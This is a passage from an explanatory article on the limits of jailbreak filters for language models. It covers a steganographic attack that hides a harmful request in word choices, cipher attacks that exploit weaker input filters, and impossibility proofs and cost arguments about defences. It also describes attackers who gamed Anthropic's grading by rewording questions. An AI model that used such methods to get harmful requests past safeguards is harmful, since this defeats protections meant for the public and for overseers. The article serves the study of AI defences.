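The attack hides such a puzzle in an innocent-looking prompt. A choice between two equally likely words, such as "big" and "large", can encode one bit. The attacker locks a harmful request in a puzzle, then uses the puzzle's bits to choose words throughout the prompt. Because the bits look random, the prompt looks like ordinary text. The model runs long enough to solve the puzzle, recovers the request and carries it out. A filter that could distinguish this prompt from an innocent one would have broken the puzzle faster than should be possible.

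The theorem proves that this works on some models, but not that it works on ChatGPT or Claude, which haven't been trained to look for puzzles encoded in a user's choice of adjectives. Ball, Gluch and colleagues admit that their model is contrived, but argue that flaws in cryptography have often looked contrived at first. Their example is a weakness in Ethereum contracts that thieves used in 2016 to steal more than $60 million.

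Real attacks already exploit the same imbalance in a cruder way, by using a cipher that a large model can decode but the smaller model filtering its inputs can't. A developer can respond by giving the filter access to the large model's activations. The theorem doesn't cover filters with this access, such as Anthropic's probe, which uses the activations after the model has decoded the text.

Another theorem covers output filters, even ones that run for longer than the model. It applies when harm is hard to judge, as in the paper's example of a complicated business plan that quietly excludes certain clients. If harm is easy to recognise in the answer, an output filter is trivial to build, according to the paper. Instructions for a known weapon are probably closer to this easy case, provided the answer isn't in code.

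### Arguments against perfection

Other proofs rule out only a perfect defence. *Why Do Aligned LLMs Remain Jailbreakable* (2026) requires a smooth function computed by the model to follow one rule exactly throughout a region of harmful inputs and a different rule exactly throughout a region of harmless ones. The paper assumes this function is analytic, which makes the requirement impossible to meet. Two analytic functions that agree on any small region of a connected domain agree on the whole domain, so the two rules would have to be the same.

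Everything here depends on the word "exactly". No analytic function equals 0 everywhere below −1 and 1 everywhere above 1, but

$$f(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-20x}}$$

comes within about two billionths of both. An error that small would hardly matter in a filter. The regions also consist of continuous vectors, while a user can enter only whole tokens.

*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) builds on Rice's theorem, which says that no program can decide, for every possible program, whether it has a given non-trivial behaviour. Because a model can write programs, no filter can pass every harmless program and block every harmful one. *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2025) argues for similar limits from Gödel's incompleteness theorem. Rice's theorem also rules out a perfect virus scanner, but people still use virus scanners. A filter can always block when it is unsure, though *No Perfect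 Guardrail* points out that what it blocks may be needed for safety.

### Immunity or cost

The people who build defences mostly accept that their defences won't be perfect, but they disagree about whether they need to be. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), which describes detectors for Google's models, calls adversarial examples a "foundational and unsolved problem". Anthropic says that no AI system on the market has perfectly robust defences.

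Ball, Gluch and colleagues argue against relying on filters, because filters can't remove the weakness even in principle. They conclude that a model's judgement has to be part of its intelligence. Nasr and colleagues apply the standard of computer security, where a defence should hold against an attacker who knows how it works and has ample resources. They accept that a breakable defence can be secure, but only if breaking it takes prohibitive resources. Adding one bit to an encryption key doubles the number of keys an attacker has to try, with almost no extra work for the defender. No defence for language models offers a comparable advantage, and one that can be broken with a few days of computing on ordinary hardware isn't secure by this standard.

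Anthropic argues that much less is enough. According to Sharma and colleagues, someone without expertise who wants to make a weapon needs detailed, correct answers at nearly every step, because he can't check them himself. If he gets a good answer 60% of the time, and the steps are independent, his chance of getting through ten steps is $0.6^{10}$, or about 0.6%. On this view, the aim is to stop universal jailbreaks, and the few that remain should take far more effort to find. The company can also watch for accounts that repeatedly set off the classifiers, and retrain the classifiers when someone breaks through, which it didn't do during the public test.

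Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, objected to the choice of goal, arguing that a jailbreak that gets answers to only some of the questions would still reveal worrying gaps. The same objection applies to the calculation above, since an attacker may need help with only two steps and find the rest in a library.

If a jailbreak takes an expert many hours to find, that effort protects the model only until the expert shares it, because others can copy it quickly. After that, protection depends on how fast the company responds. The company can't respond at all with an open model, because anyone can run the weights without the classifiers. Prompt injection is even harder to deter, because one planted text can reach every agent that opens the page, so an attack that works once in 200 times may still be worth the effort.

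Rando and colleagues explain that experiments can't easily settle this disagreement because a general-purpose model, unlike an image classifier, has no single task to secure. Neither "immune" nor "costly" therefore has a fixed meaning. Anthropic ran into this difficulty in its own tests. The best attacks on its early system mostly exploited the grading, either by rewording a question until it was nearly harmless or by eliciting answers so long that they happened to include enough of the expected details. In the public test, four people passed all eight levels. Anthropic judged that one had found a universal jailbreak, another was borderline and two had not found one.
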